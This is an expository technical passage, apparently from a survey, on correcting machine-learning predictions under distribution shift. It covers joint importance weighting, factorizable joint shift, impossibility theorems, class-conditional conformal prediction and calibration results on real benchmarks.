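The target-trained model scores close to 0.601, the best possible score on the reconstructed hexagon for a model that predicts a mean and a variance. The true distribution would score 0.424. The difference of about 0.18 comes from describing a flat distribution with a bell curve, and no correction for the shift could remove it.

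### Why the older corrections fail

The covariate shift method weights the source data by wealth. A flexible model can fit each level of wealth separately, so giving one level more weight than another barely changes its predictions. They stay near the source posterior, which is wrong almost everywhere.

Label shift fails because wealth is distributed differently within each state of health. In the source, 20% of healthy people and 50% of unhealthy people are poor, compared with 33% and 67% in the target. The estimated share of healthy people then depends on how the method uses wealth:

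- Comparing only the shares of rich and poor people gives 0% healthy. Of the source's healthy people, 80% are rich, as are 50% of its unhealthy ones. Since 50% of the target is rich, the only mixture that fits has no healthy people.
- Using the best guesses of a classifier for "healthy" and "unhealthy", which predicts "healthy" only above a wealth of 0.75, gives 37%.
- Expectation-maximisation (EM) with the exact source posterior gives 27%.

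The true share is 50%, compared with 24% in the source. If label shift held, all three estimates would agree apart from sampling error.

The second estimate would have helped. Reweighting the reconstructed data to 37% healthy and fitting the model perfectly would lower the NLL to about 0.64, close to JIADA's score. Black box shift correction is designed for classes, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers applied it to a numerical label. Its score of 0.773 therefore shows only that one version failed, and other label shift corrections might do better on these data.

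The mixture check would have shown that the assumption was false. In the source, people with wealth just above 0 are twice as common as people with wealth just below 0, among both the healthy and the unhealthy. Any mixture of the two groups therefore has a jump at 0 that the target lacks.

Domain invariance is impossible here because 24% of the source and 50% of the target are healthy. With fully aligned features, a model's average predicted probability of being healthy would be the same in both domains, so if it were correct for the source, it would be 26 percentage points too low for the target.

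IWDAN allows the proportions to differ, but it needs sufficient features that satisfy GLS. No such features exist in this example, as He and colleagues prove. Every level of wealth has a different distribution of health, so GLS can hold only if label shift holds, and label shift fails here. Feature alignment is mainly good at discarding irrelevant information, and with a single input the encoder has none to discard.

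### Joint importance aligning

The proposed method, joint importance aligning (JIA), trains one network $U(x)$ to estimate the input's factor in the importance weight and another, $V(y)$, to estimate the label's. If some target labels are available, the two networks minimise

$$L_{\text{sup}}=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\bigl[\log(1+U(X)V(Y))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\Bigl[\log\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{U(X)V(Y)}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

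This is the usual loss for a classifier that has to tell source pairs from target pairs, where $w/(1+w)$ is the predicted probability that a pair with weight $w=U(x)V(y)$ came from the target. At a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{P_S(x,y)\,w-P_T(x,y)}{w(1+w)},$$

which is zero exactly when $w=P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y)$. Under FJS a product of two factors can equal this ratio everywhere, so with unlimited data the supervised version finds the true weights.

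In unsupervised adaptation the target pairs are missing. JIA then replaces $V(y)$ with its average over the source labels at each input,

$$\tilde V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[V(Y)\mid X=x],$$

and minimises the same kind of loss over inputs alone:

$$L_{\text{unsup}}=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\bigl[\log(1+U(X)\tilde V(X))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\Bigl[\log\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{U(X)\tilde V(X)}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The minimum is now at $U(x)\tilde V(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, where the weighted source has the same distribution of wealth as the target. The true factors satisfy this condition. At a wealth of −0.5, the average health factor in the source is 2 × 1/9 + ½ × 8/9 = 2/3. Multiplying it by the wealth factor of 2 gives 4/3, which equals the required 120/90.

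But setting $V(y)=1$ everywhere and $U=4/3$ at this wealth also satisfies the condition. Setting $V(y)=1$ and $U(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ always reaches the minimum. This is the covariate shift solution, and it leaves the probability of being healthy at 1/9. He and colleagues call it trivial because it leaves out the label's factor. More data would not rule it out, since it fits the target's wealth distribution exactly.

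To avoid this solution, they restrict $U$ to a small number of values. A classifier $C$ sorts the inputs into $K$ groups, each with a score $s_k$, and

$$U(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,C_k(x),$$

where $C_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to group $k$.

Suppose $U$ takes one value for poor people and another for rich people. This rules out the covariate shift solution, which needs a weight that varies within each group. In terms of counts, that weight rises from 1 to 1.6 as wealth goes from −1 to 0, drops to 0.8 just above 0, and rises again to 2. Since $U$ is constant within each group, $V$ must account for this variation, and the only $V$ that does is four times as large for healthy people as for unhealthy ones. In this example, a two-valued $U$ and unlimited data are therefore enough to recover the true weights.

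However, the formula as written does not limit $U$ to $K$ values. The group probabilities can be anything between 0 and 1, so even with two groups $U$ can take every value between $s_1$ and $s_2$. With scores of 0.5 and 2.5, a flexible classifier could reproduce the covariate shift solution almost exactly. The restriction works only if training produces a classifier that is nearly certain of each person's group. This seems to have happened in the experiment, since He and colleagues report that the method separated rich from poor at 0 without being told where to divide them and gave similar weights for different values of $K$.

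JIADA combines JIA with DANN, multiplying each source example's label loss and domain loss by $U(x)V(y)$. The weighted label loss corrects the predictions by making the label predictor count each healthy patient at a wealth of −0.5 four times as heavily as an unhealthy one. If the weights are right, the weighted source already has the target's wealth distribution, so DANN has nothing left to align. The weights probably account for the whole improvement, but He and colleagues did not report a version with the weights and without the alignment.

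### How much the restriction assumes

The true wealth factor in this dataset has the form the restriction allows, with one value below 0 and another above it. The factor is unlikely to have this form for a real hospital's patients. If the chance of attending the hospital rose steadily with wealth, a $U$ with two values could not represent that relationship, and $V$ would have to account for part of the difference. The method would then adjust the probabilities for a difference in health that might not exist.

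Covariate shift could produce the same target wealth distribution as in the experiment. The correct probability at a wealth of −0.5 would then be 1/9, but JIADA would still predict 1/3 because it would receive the same source data and target inputs. The experiment did not include a case like this, or any other in which the restriction is wrong. It shows, in one dataset with a single input, that JIA can recover the weights when its assumptions hold.

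Tasche criticised JIA in 2022 on three grounds. The first is that $\tilde V(x)$ averages over the source posterior, which suggested to Tasche that He and colleagues had implicitly assumed an unchanged posterior, and that the drift towards the covariate shift solution was therefore no surprise. This objection seems mistaken. For any FJS with factors $u$ and $v$, adding up the weighted source over all labels gives

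$$\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}=\sum_y u(x)\,v(y)\,P_S(y\mid x)=u(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[v(Y)\mid X=x],$$

whether or not the posterior changes. The same equation appears in a theorem in Tasche's 2026 paper, which makes no assumption of covariate shift. The collapse happens because $U$ can take any value at each input, so it can make up for any choice of $V$.

He and colleagues divided the inputs into groups to stop $U$ from fitting every point separately, and they appealed to the smoothness of the weights. The second objection, that they did not explain the grouping, is therefore overstated. But smoothness is not a reason to expect a few constant values with jumps between them, and they offered no proof that the restriction leads to the true factors in general.

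Tasche's third and most serious objection is that the inputs do not fully determine an FJS without target labels or further assumptions. The restriction to $K$ groups is one such assumption, and target inputs alone cannot confirm it. Tasche therefore advised caution in using JIA.

### Using outside information about the labels

Tasche proposed two alternatives for class labels. The first sets the label factor equal to the change in class proportions and estimates those proportions by EM, as under label shift. With health split into two classes, this gives the 27% above, so it would hardly improve the predictions. The second takes the target class proportions from an outside source, such as a national statistics office, and solves for the label factor. Tasche proves that, for two classes, exactly one solution exists under mild conditions.

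The second alternative works well here. Suppose a survey shows that half of society is healthy, and the target inputs show that half is rich. We first rescale the four source counts so that the poor and the rich each total 1,500 people. We then rescale the healthy and the unhealthy to 1,500 each. This shifts the wealth totals slightly, so we repeat both steps. The number of poor, healthy people rises from 125 to 375 after the first round, 485 after the second and 498 after the third, approaching the correct 500. The other three counts also approach their true values. Each step multiplies a whole wealth group or a whole health group by one number, so the final weights factorize into a wealth factor and a health factor.

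This procedure needs no individual target labels and no assumption about the shape of $U$, but it still depends on FJS and on an accurate survey of the right population. Tasche's 2026 paper extends it to numerical labels. The survey would then have to supply the whole distribution of health instead of a single percentage, and the paper does not prove that the repeated rescaling converges.

### Tests on real data

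He and colleagues presented their work at a 2021 workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, and named larger datasets and real tasks as the next step. No published test of JIA on real data appears to have followed. *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of adaptation methods, covers cases where the label proportions and the inputs within each class both change. It found that existing methods were brittle under such shifts and that simple fixes improved them. This supports He and colleagues' concern about the older methods, but it is not evidence for JIA. Changes in real data also may not factorize.

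## What unlabelled target data cannot settle

In the synthetic test, two different sets of weights fitted the hospital's records and society's wealth distribution perfectly, and JIA found the right set only because of a restriction on the wealth factor. A similar ambiguity affects every method that works without target labels. We can learn $P_S(X,Y)$ from the source data and $P_T(X)$ from the target inputs, but a model should predict $P_T(Y\mid X)$. For any posterior $r(y\mid x)$, a population with joint distribution $P_T(x)\,r(y\mid x)$ has the same input distribution as the target, so only an assumption can link the target posterior to the source.

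### Factorizable joint shift as two successive shifts

Factorizable joint shift (FJS) only loosely constrains how the target distribution relates to the source. Tasche showed in 2026 that every FJS amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The label shift multiplies the source distribution by the label factor $v(y)$, divided by its average so that the probabilities still add up to 1. This changes the label proportions but not the distribution of inputs within each label. The covariate shift then multiplies the result by the input factor $u(x)$, again rescaled, which changes the distribution of inputs but keeps the posterior that the label shift produced. Together, the two steps give the weight $u(x)\,v(y)$. The shifts can also come in the opposite order.

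For example, a cancer might become more common in a region, and a new clinic might then take over most of the patients with large tumours. The table starts with the oncology centre's 1,000 patients and triples the ratio of malignant to benign tumours.

| Patients | Source | After the label shift | After the covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, malignant | 180 | 360 | 177 |
| Large, benign | 120 | 80 | 39 |
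| Small, malignant | 70 | 140 | 196 |
| Small, benign | 630 | 420 | 588 |

The share of malignant tumours rises from 25% to 50% in the label shift, then falls to 37% in the covariate shift. The last column has 216 large and 784 small tumours, the same counts as the regional hospital in the original example. That hospital's scans are therefore equally consistent with this pair of shifts, label shift alone (10% malignant) and covariate shift alone (21% malignant).

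Many other combinations of label shift and covariate shift fit too, because the covariate shift can bring the share of large tumours back to 21.6% whatever the label shift does to it.

| $v(\text{malignant})/v(\text{benign})$ | Probability of malignancy, large | Probability of malignancy, small | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3.7% |
| 1/3 (label shift) | 0.33 | 0.04 | 10.0% |
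| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 37.3% |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 59.3% |

This follows from Tasche's 2022 result for two classes. If the input carries some information about the label but never fully determines it, exactly one FJS fits the target inputs for each class share strictly between 0% and 100%. Assuming FJS therefore does not rule out any cancer rate in that range, and every probability changes from one row of the table to another.

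Knowing the cancer rate would pick out one row. With numerical labels, many label distributions can fit the unlabelled target data even under the narrower assumption of label shift, as in the earlier example with a two-valued input.

### A known default rate still leaves a choice

Lenders often know the overall default rate or have to assume one. A bank has a score for each current borrower and an estimate, perhaps from a stress test, of how many will default, but it can't yet know which ones. In 2025 Tasche compared eight ways of adjusting default probabilities to match such an estimate.

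Scores in the example are whole numbers from 0 to 16, and higher scores mean more risk. In the source, 1% of borrowers default. Scores follow a binomial distribution with 16 trials and a success probability of 0.4 for borrowers who repay and 0.55 for those who default. In the target, 5% default and the scores are much more spread out. The average score falls from 6.4 to 4.8, but the share of borrowers scoring 12 or more rises from 0.6% to about 5%.

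Three of the methods change the source probabilities in a fixed way. Capped scaling multiplies them all by the same number and sets any result above 1 to 1. The label shift method applies the posterior correction for a change from 1% to 5%. The FJS method multiplies all the odds by the number that makes the average probability 5%.

The other five methods assume that the target probability is an increasing function of the source probability or score, and choose the function by matching two quantities. The average probability should be 5%, and the implied AUROC should equal the source's. Logistic CSPD, for instance, uses

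$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=a\,\log\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}+b$$

and solves for $a$ and $b$. (CSPD stands for covariate shift with posterior drift.) Fixing $a=1$ would give the FJS method. Normal CSPD replaces the log-odds with quantiles of a bell curve, and Platt scaling makes the target log-odds a straight-line function of the source probability itself. The two methods called QMM, for quasi-moment matching, start from an assumed shape for the curve behind the AUROC.

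| Method | Average probability | Implied AUROC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, before the shift | 1.0% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| Capped scaling | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Label shift | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| FJS | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Platt scaling | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| ROC-based QMM | 4.9% | 0.799 | 0.191 |
| Two-parameter QMM | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Logistic CSPD | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |
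| Normal CSPD | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.192 |

The label shift method misses the required 5% because the target scores do not fit its assumption. A mixture of 95% repaying and 5% defaulting borrowers from the source would have 0.9% of scores at 12 or above, compared with about 5% in the target. The correction assigns a default probability of 0.43 to a score of 12, so the additional high scores raise the average predicted probability to 6%.

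The last column is a proxy for a capital requirement. The formulas in international banking rules that convert default probabilities into capital are concave or nearly so, like the square root. Under a concave formula, the same average risk requires less capital if it is concentrated in a few borrowers. For example, the average square root is 0.224 if every borrower has a 5% risk, but 0.158 if half have a 10% risk and the rest have none. If capital were proportional to the average square root, a bank using normal CSPD would hold 45% more capital than one using capped scaling, for the same borrowers and the same default rate.

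Tasche favours keeping the AUROC fixed, arguing that the default rate itself does not affect it and that the resulting capital figures are suitably cautious. A bank may reasonably prefer cautious figures, but that preference is not evidence about the borrowers. AUROC depends on the mix of borrowers, because a population with more very high and very low scores is usually easier to rank. If the FJS probabilities were correct, the flatter CSPD curve would overstate the risk of the safest borrowers and understate that of the riskiest.

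The example does not specify who defaults in the target, so it provides no correct probabilities to compare with the methods' outputs. Even matching both the default rate and the AUROC does not fully determine the probabilities, since Platt scaling matches both and still gives 0.179 instead of 0.192.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved limits that apply to every algorithm without target labels. It considered three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some classifier from a known simple class has a low error in both populations, and covariate shift holds. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough for successful adaptation. The paper proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

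Their basic example alternates source and target inputs along a line. Suppose each population has 1,000 points, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both populations, so there is no input at which the posteriors could differ. The input distributions are also very similar, in the sense that their shares in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet a classifier that learns the source perfectly mislabels every target point.

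The proof compares this target with another in which every target point has label 0. An algorithm receives the same labelled source data and the same target inputs in both cases, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more.

Models that give probabilities instead of best guesses have the same problem. Let $m$ be the average probability that a model gives to label 1 on the target data. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies is $1-m$ if every label is 1, and $m$ if every label is 0. These gaps add up to 1, so no model can be well calibrated in both cases. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 in each. A prediction set containing both labels is always correct, but it gives the user no information about which label is the true one.

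A second pair of examples concerns reweighting. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it.

| | Target labels all 1 (covariate shift) | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without weights (cut-off at 0.7) | 100% | 0% |
| Error with weights (cut-off at 1) | 0% | 100% |

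Without weights, the best cut-off misclassifies the top tenth of the source so that it can classify the rest correctly. Weighting makes only that top tenth count. Whether this makes the classifier much better or much worse depends entirely on the target labels, and everything the algorithm can observe is the same in both columns.

Covariate shift can still be a useful assumption despite these theorems, whose constructions rely on target inputs that the source never contains, or contains so rarely that a realistic sample would miss them. If the source covers the target and the source sample is large enough, the assumption determines the target posterior, and the weighting methods described earlier can use it.

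The number of examples needed for domain adaptation depends on the problem. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even under very strong assumptions, this number grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled target data are provably useful under the right assumptions.

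### Symmetry and the search for a map

Under some strong assumptions, unlabelled target inputs are enough to adapt a source classifier to the target domain. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, assume that an invertible map turns each target input into a source input with the same label probabilities. For example, a scanner might stretch or rotate every image in the same way. If the inputs allow only one map between the two distributions, a model can use it to translate target inputs and then apply the source classifier.

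The difficulty is symmetry. If both sets of inputs are spread evenly around a circle, every rotation aligns them, but different rotations can attach different labels to the same point. More generally, suppose that two linear maps $T_1$ and $T_2$ both turn the target distribution into the source distribution. Applying the inverse of $T_1$ and then $T_2$ to the source gives the source distribution again, so

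$$S=T_2T_1^{-1}$$

is a symmetry of the source. If the source has no linear symmetry except leaving every point where it is, then $T_1=T_2$ and the data determine the map.

This explains why feature alignment failed earlier on two intervals. Inputs spread evenly over an interval have the same distribution after a reflection, so both the correct encoder and the reversed one aligned them. An asymmetric distribution would rule out the reversed linear map. Allowing nonlinear maps would bring the ambiguity back, because any two continuous distributions on a line can be aligned by either an increasing map or a decreasing one.

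Gulrajani and Hashimoto give conditions for ruling out symmetries in higher dimensions. Rotations and reflections are ruled out if the data spread by a different amount in each principal direction and are lopsided along all of them. General linear maps can also stretch the data, which hides differences in spread, so the condition for them uses third moments, which measure skewness across several dimensions.

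They also propose a practical test called CERTIFY, which applies a random rotation to part of a dataset and checks whether a mapping algorithm recovers it. With 70,000 MNIST images, each reduced to 32 numbers, the test showed that two valid maps could send the same image to points at most 0.56 apart. With a million images, most of them altered copies, the limit fell to 0.16. The median distance from an image to the nearest one of a different digit was 0.51, so the remaining ambiguity should rarely matter.

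CERTIFY can show that at most one linear map fits the inputs, but not that this map preserves the labels. Assuming a label-preserving map amounts to assuming domain invariance with invertible features, so the two domains must also have equal class proportions. If the share of malignant tumours changes along with the scanner, correcting the images for the scanner change will generally leave the input distributions different, and a map that aligns the distributions may mix up the diagnoses.

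When several maps fit, the model's probabilities should reflect the disagreement between them. Gulrajani and Hashimoto train several alignment models from different random starting points and treat each model's predictions as a possible labelling of the target data. They then train a final classifier to minimise its loss under the worst of these labellings. If equally good maps label an image as a 3 and as an 8, the classifier minimises its worst-case loss by splitting its probability between the two.

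They compared this method with ADDA, a relative of DANN with separate encoders for source and target, after temperature scaling on source data. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.66 to 0.10 when adapting between red and green versions of MNIST, and from 0.24 to 0.04 when adapting between photographs and quick drawings of ten kinds of object. The improvement depends on the random restarts finding different maps. If all eight models in the set made the same mistake, the final classifier would make it confidently too.

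### Coverage for every class

Prediction sets are another way to express uncertainty, but their average coverage can be high even when they usually miss one diagnosis. If 10% of tumours are malignant, sets that contain the true label for 96% of benign and 36% of malignant tumours have 90% coverage overall. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, ask what it takes to reach 90% coverage in every class.

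Conformal prediction can do this with a separate threshold for each label. The smallest threshold that works for label $c$ is the 90% quantile of the scores among target cases whose true label is $c$. Finding it requires $P_T(X\mid Y=c)$, which target inputs alone do not determine.

Han and colleagues prove that this can make the sets larger than necessary, however much unlabelled data is available. In an invented example of their construction, a hospital has 1,000 patients. The scans of 200 look typical of cancer, and 50 of these patients have it. Another 100 have tumours that look harmless, and the other 700 patients have no cancer. The hospital's scans are compatible with two possibilities:

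- **No hidden cancers:** all 100 harmless-looking tumours are benign, so 50 patients have cancer.
- **Hidden cancers:** all 100 harmless-looking tumours are malignant, so 150 patients have cancer.

If there are hidden cancers, 90% coverage requires "malignant" to be in the prediction sets of at least 135 of the 150 cancer patients. At most 50 of these patients are in the typical-looking group, so the sets for at least 85 of the 100 harmless-looking tumours must also include "malignant". A method without target labels cannot distinguish this case from one with no hidden cancers, so it must include the label just as often in both. When there are no hidden cancers, these extra labels are useless, and the average set is at least 0.085 labels larger than it needs to be.

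In general, let $m$ be the share of all patients whose tumours look harmless (0.1 here), $\mu$ the share of all patients who both look typical and belong to the class (0.05 here), and $\theta=m/(m+\mu)$. For coverage $1-\alpha$ with $\theta>\alpha$, the unavoidable excess is

$$\beta=\frac{m(\theta-\alpha)}{\theta}.$$

Randomizing the sets does not help, because the random choices also have the same distribution in both cases. Always listing every label would satisfy the coverage requirement without any target data, so the theorem is about how large the sets must be to guarantee coverage.

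Few doctors would believe that harmless-looking tumours are either all benign or all malignant. The theorem allows both extremes because it does not restrict how the posterior changes. Medical knowledge that narrowed the range of possible posteriors would also reduce the loss.

### How many target labels are enough

Labelled target cases remove the ambiguity. Han and colleagues propose an audit that sorts the scores of $m$ labelled cases from each class and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if at least $k$ of the scores fall below the true 90% quantile. Each score does so with probability at most 0.9, so the binomial distribution bounds the probability that the threshold is too low for every $k$. The audit uses the smallest $k$ that keeps this bound at or below $\delta/(2K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence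 that every class reaches its coverage.

With very few labels, even the highest score is not safe. All $m$ scores fall below the quantile with probability up to $0.9^m$, so a finite threshold requires

$$0.9^m\le\frac{\delta}{2K}.$$

For 60 classes and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.00042, and the smallest $m$ that satisfies the condition is 74. If a class has fewer than 74 labels, the audit sets that class's threshold to infinity and includes the class in every prediction set.

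| Classes | Labels per class for finite thresholds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |

Finite thresholds can still be much too high. The audit needs on the order of $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$ labels in total to bring every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, as long as enough scores lie near each threshold. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many labels. A similar rule applies if $\varepsilon$ measures excess coverage. For 60 classes, guaranteeing coverage between 90% and 95% in every class takes about 6,200 labels per class under the closed-form bound, but fewer than 1,500 under the exact binomial calculation.

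Han and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this order if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance. The proof arranges the classes in pairs where one class needs a higher threshold than the other, but the method isn't told which. Anyone who has thresholds accurate to within $\varepsilon$ can tell which class it is in every pair. With $n$ labels for a pair, the chance of getting it wrong is at least roughly $e^{-C\varepsilon^2n}$ for some constant $C$. To get all $K/2$ pairs right, this chance has to be at most around $1/K$ for each, so $n$ must be at least around $\log K/\varepsilon^2$.

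These counts assume that the hospital can request labels by class, but it usually has to label patients before it knows which class they belong to. If 10% of tumours are malignant, finding 42 malignant ones takes 420 biopsies on average. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 31,395 random cases still left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

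### Class coverage in real data

Han and colleagues then measured how source-based prediction sets perform under real and artificial shifts. They compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, using source labels to set both for 90% coverage. For action recognition, they used NTU, a collection of 60 human actions recorded as moving skeletons, and tested on new people, a new camera angle, and a different collection, N-UCLA, recorded with another sensor. For images, they added noise to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and also tested shifts from clip art to photographs in Office-Home and from sketches to photographs in DomainNet.

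Each cell gives the result with one threshold and then with separate thresholds. "Weakest tenth" is the average coverage of the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 60 | 88.1%, 88.1% | 73.5%, 81.0% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.85, 4.74 |
| NTU, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4%, 92.8% | 82.6%, 89.7% | 80.3%, 87.5% | 4.17, 5.21 |
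| NTU to N-UCLA | 5 | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 100 | 83.8%, 82.4% | 56.4%, 70.6% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 98.1%, 97.4% | 81.5%, 89.3% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 97.2%, 94.5% | 86.9%, 78.0% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |

High overall coverage can hide poor coverage for individual classes. On Office-Home, a single threshold gave 98.1% coverage overall, but the prediction sets for one kind of object contained the right answer only 19.2% of the time. Separate thresholds raised this to 86.4% but doubled the size of the sets. On DomainNet, separate thresholds nearly tripled the size of the sets and lowered coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. With the new sensor, both approaches failed completely for at least one action.

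The source thresholds alone did not indicate which outcome to expect. This is consistent with the theorem but does not test it, because the theorem concerns the worst possible shift and these results cover only six particular shifts.

A few target labels can give worse coverage than many source labels. On NTU with new people, ordinary separate thresholds calculated from 19 target labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth, compared with 79.3% from source labels in the same experiment. Target labels gave better coverage from around 42 per class. These ordinary thresholds are designed to give 90% coverage on average over repeated samples, and do not guarantee that all 60 classes reach it at once. The audit does guarantee this, but its sets are 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones with 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large with 149.

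### Assumptions that escape the theorem

Han and colleagues stress that their result applies only when nothing links the target posterior to the source. Weighted conformal prediction can recover the missing thresholds under covariate shift if the source covers the target, and separate source thresholds remain correct under label shift.

In simulations of the second case with 10 and 60 classes, separate source thresholds, with no correction for shift, gave the worst class a coverage of 88.7% to 89.2%. Weighting by inputs would be right under covariate shift, but here it corrected for the wrong shift and lowered that coverage to between 79.9% and 86.5%.

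Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, allow inputs within a class to change, but only by a limited distance. They also assume equal label proportions and a classifier whose scores change gradually as the input moves. Their simplest method treats the classifier's best guesses for target inputs as if they were true labels and calculates the conformal threshold from them. Coverage is then at least

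$$1-\alpha-L_S-\gamma\rho.$$

Here $L_S$ is the source loss, which counts an example fully if the classifier gets it wrong and partly if it gets it right by a small margin. $\rho$ is the maximum distance that inputs move within a class, and $\gamma$ is the maximum rate at which the classifier's margin changes with distance. If $L_S=0.05$ and $\gamma\rho=0.10$, a nominal coverage of 80% guarantees an actual coverage of at least 65%. The value of $\rho$ has to come from knowledge of the sensor or the process behind the data, because target inputs do not determine it.

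Even when the guarantee holds, this method's coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, because each set contains either the classifier's best guess or nothing. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the best guess with a random label when the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. They use source labels to decide how much uncertainty should trigger the replacement. The table shows coverage at a nominal 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

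| Data and noise level | Source labels | Best guesses | Best guesses and random labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.41) | 33.4% (0.80) | 52.5% (2.27) | 80.3% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% (0.86) | 49.5% (0.80) | 90.9% (3.84) | 79.8% (2.34) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% (0.83) | 29.1% (0.79) | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% (4.52) | 42.0% (0.80) | 93.1% (15.23) | 79.6% (5.76) |

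Random labels helped in all four cases, but coverage still ranged from 27 points too low to 13 points too high. Without target labels, a user could not tell whether coverage was too low or too high. The guarantee and the measurements both concern overall coverage, so coverage for an individual class could be much worse.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) make no assumption about the shift and instead use a small labelled target sample. They train a second model on half of it to predict when the original classifier will be wrong. With two classes, the second model's output directly gives new class probabilities. If the classifier predicts "malignant" and the second model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new probability of malignancy is 0.7. Ordinary conformal prediction on the other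 half of the sample then guarantees overall coverage, even if the second model is poor.

Another version groups inputs by how reliable the second model predicts the classifier will be, then calibrates each group separately. This prevents easy cases from offsetting failures on difficult ones. But if the second model groups cases wrongly, coverage can fall short on the cases that are actually difficult.

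Neither version of the method from Zhou and colleagues guarantees coverage for each diagnosis, but the number of labels does not have to grow with the number of classes. At 90% coverage, the basic version can produce a finite threshold from nine calibration cases in total, plus those used to train the second model, while the class-by-class audit needs 4,440 for 60 classes.

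## Calibration measured on real shifts

To test calibration under shift, researchers use datasets with labels in both populations. They hide the target labels while a method adjusts the model, then use them to score its probabilities. Most report the ECE of the model's best guess, given here in percent. They also report the result of recalibrating the same model with target labels, which shows how much improvement was possible.

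### Temperature scaling with source labels

The simplest approach is to assume no shift, recalibrate the model on held-out source data and use it unchanged on the target. The usual recalibration method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 2.

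*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a low temperature suits correct predictions and a high temperature suits wrong ones. A temperature that suits the source is therefore usually too low for a target where the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a two-class network's logits always differ by 4.4, which gives it a confidence of 0.99. If it is right for 90% of source cases, the best temperature is 2, which lowers its confidence to 0.9. If it is right for only 60% of target cases, the best temperature there is about 11, and keeping the source temperature gives an ECE of 30%.

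Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that this kind of recalibration fails to keep models calibrated under shift. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, measured the problem in models after domain adaptation. They used MDD and MCD, two adversarial methods related to DANN, on three image datasets: Office-Home, VisDA and ImageNet-Sketch, where the shift is from photographs to sketches of 1,000 kinds of object. They also used Amazon reviews of four types of product.

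The table gives the ECE after each kind of recalibration. CPCS is the importance-weighting method of Park and colleagues, and TransCal is the method Wang and colleagues proposed.

| Model and data | None | Temperature, source labels | CPCS | TransCal | Temperature, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDD, Office-Home | 22.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| MDD, ImageNet-Sketch | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
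| MDD, VisDA | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MCD, Office-Home | 28.4 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| MCD, ImageNet-Sketch | 18.3 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| MCD, VisDA | 25.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 16.7 | 9.2 | not reported | 5.9 | 2.2 |

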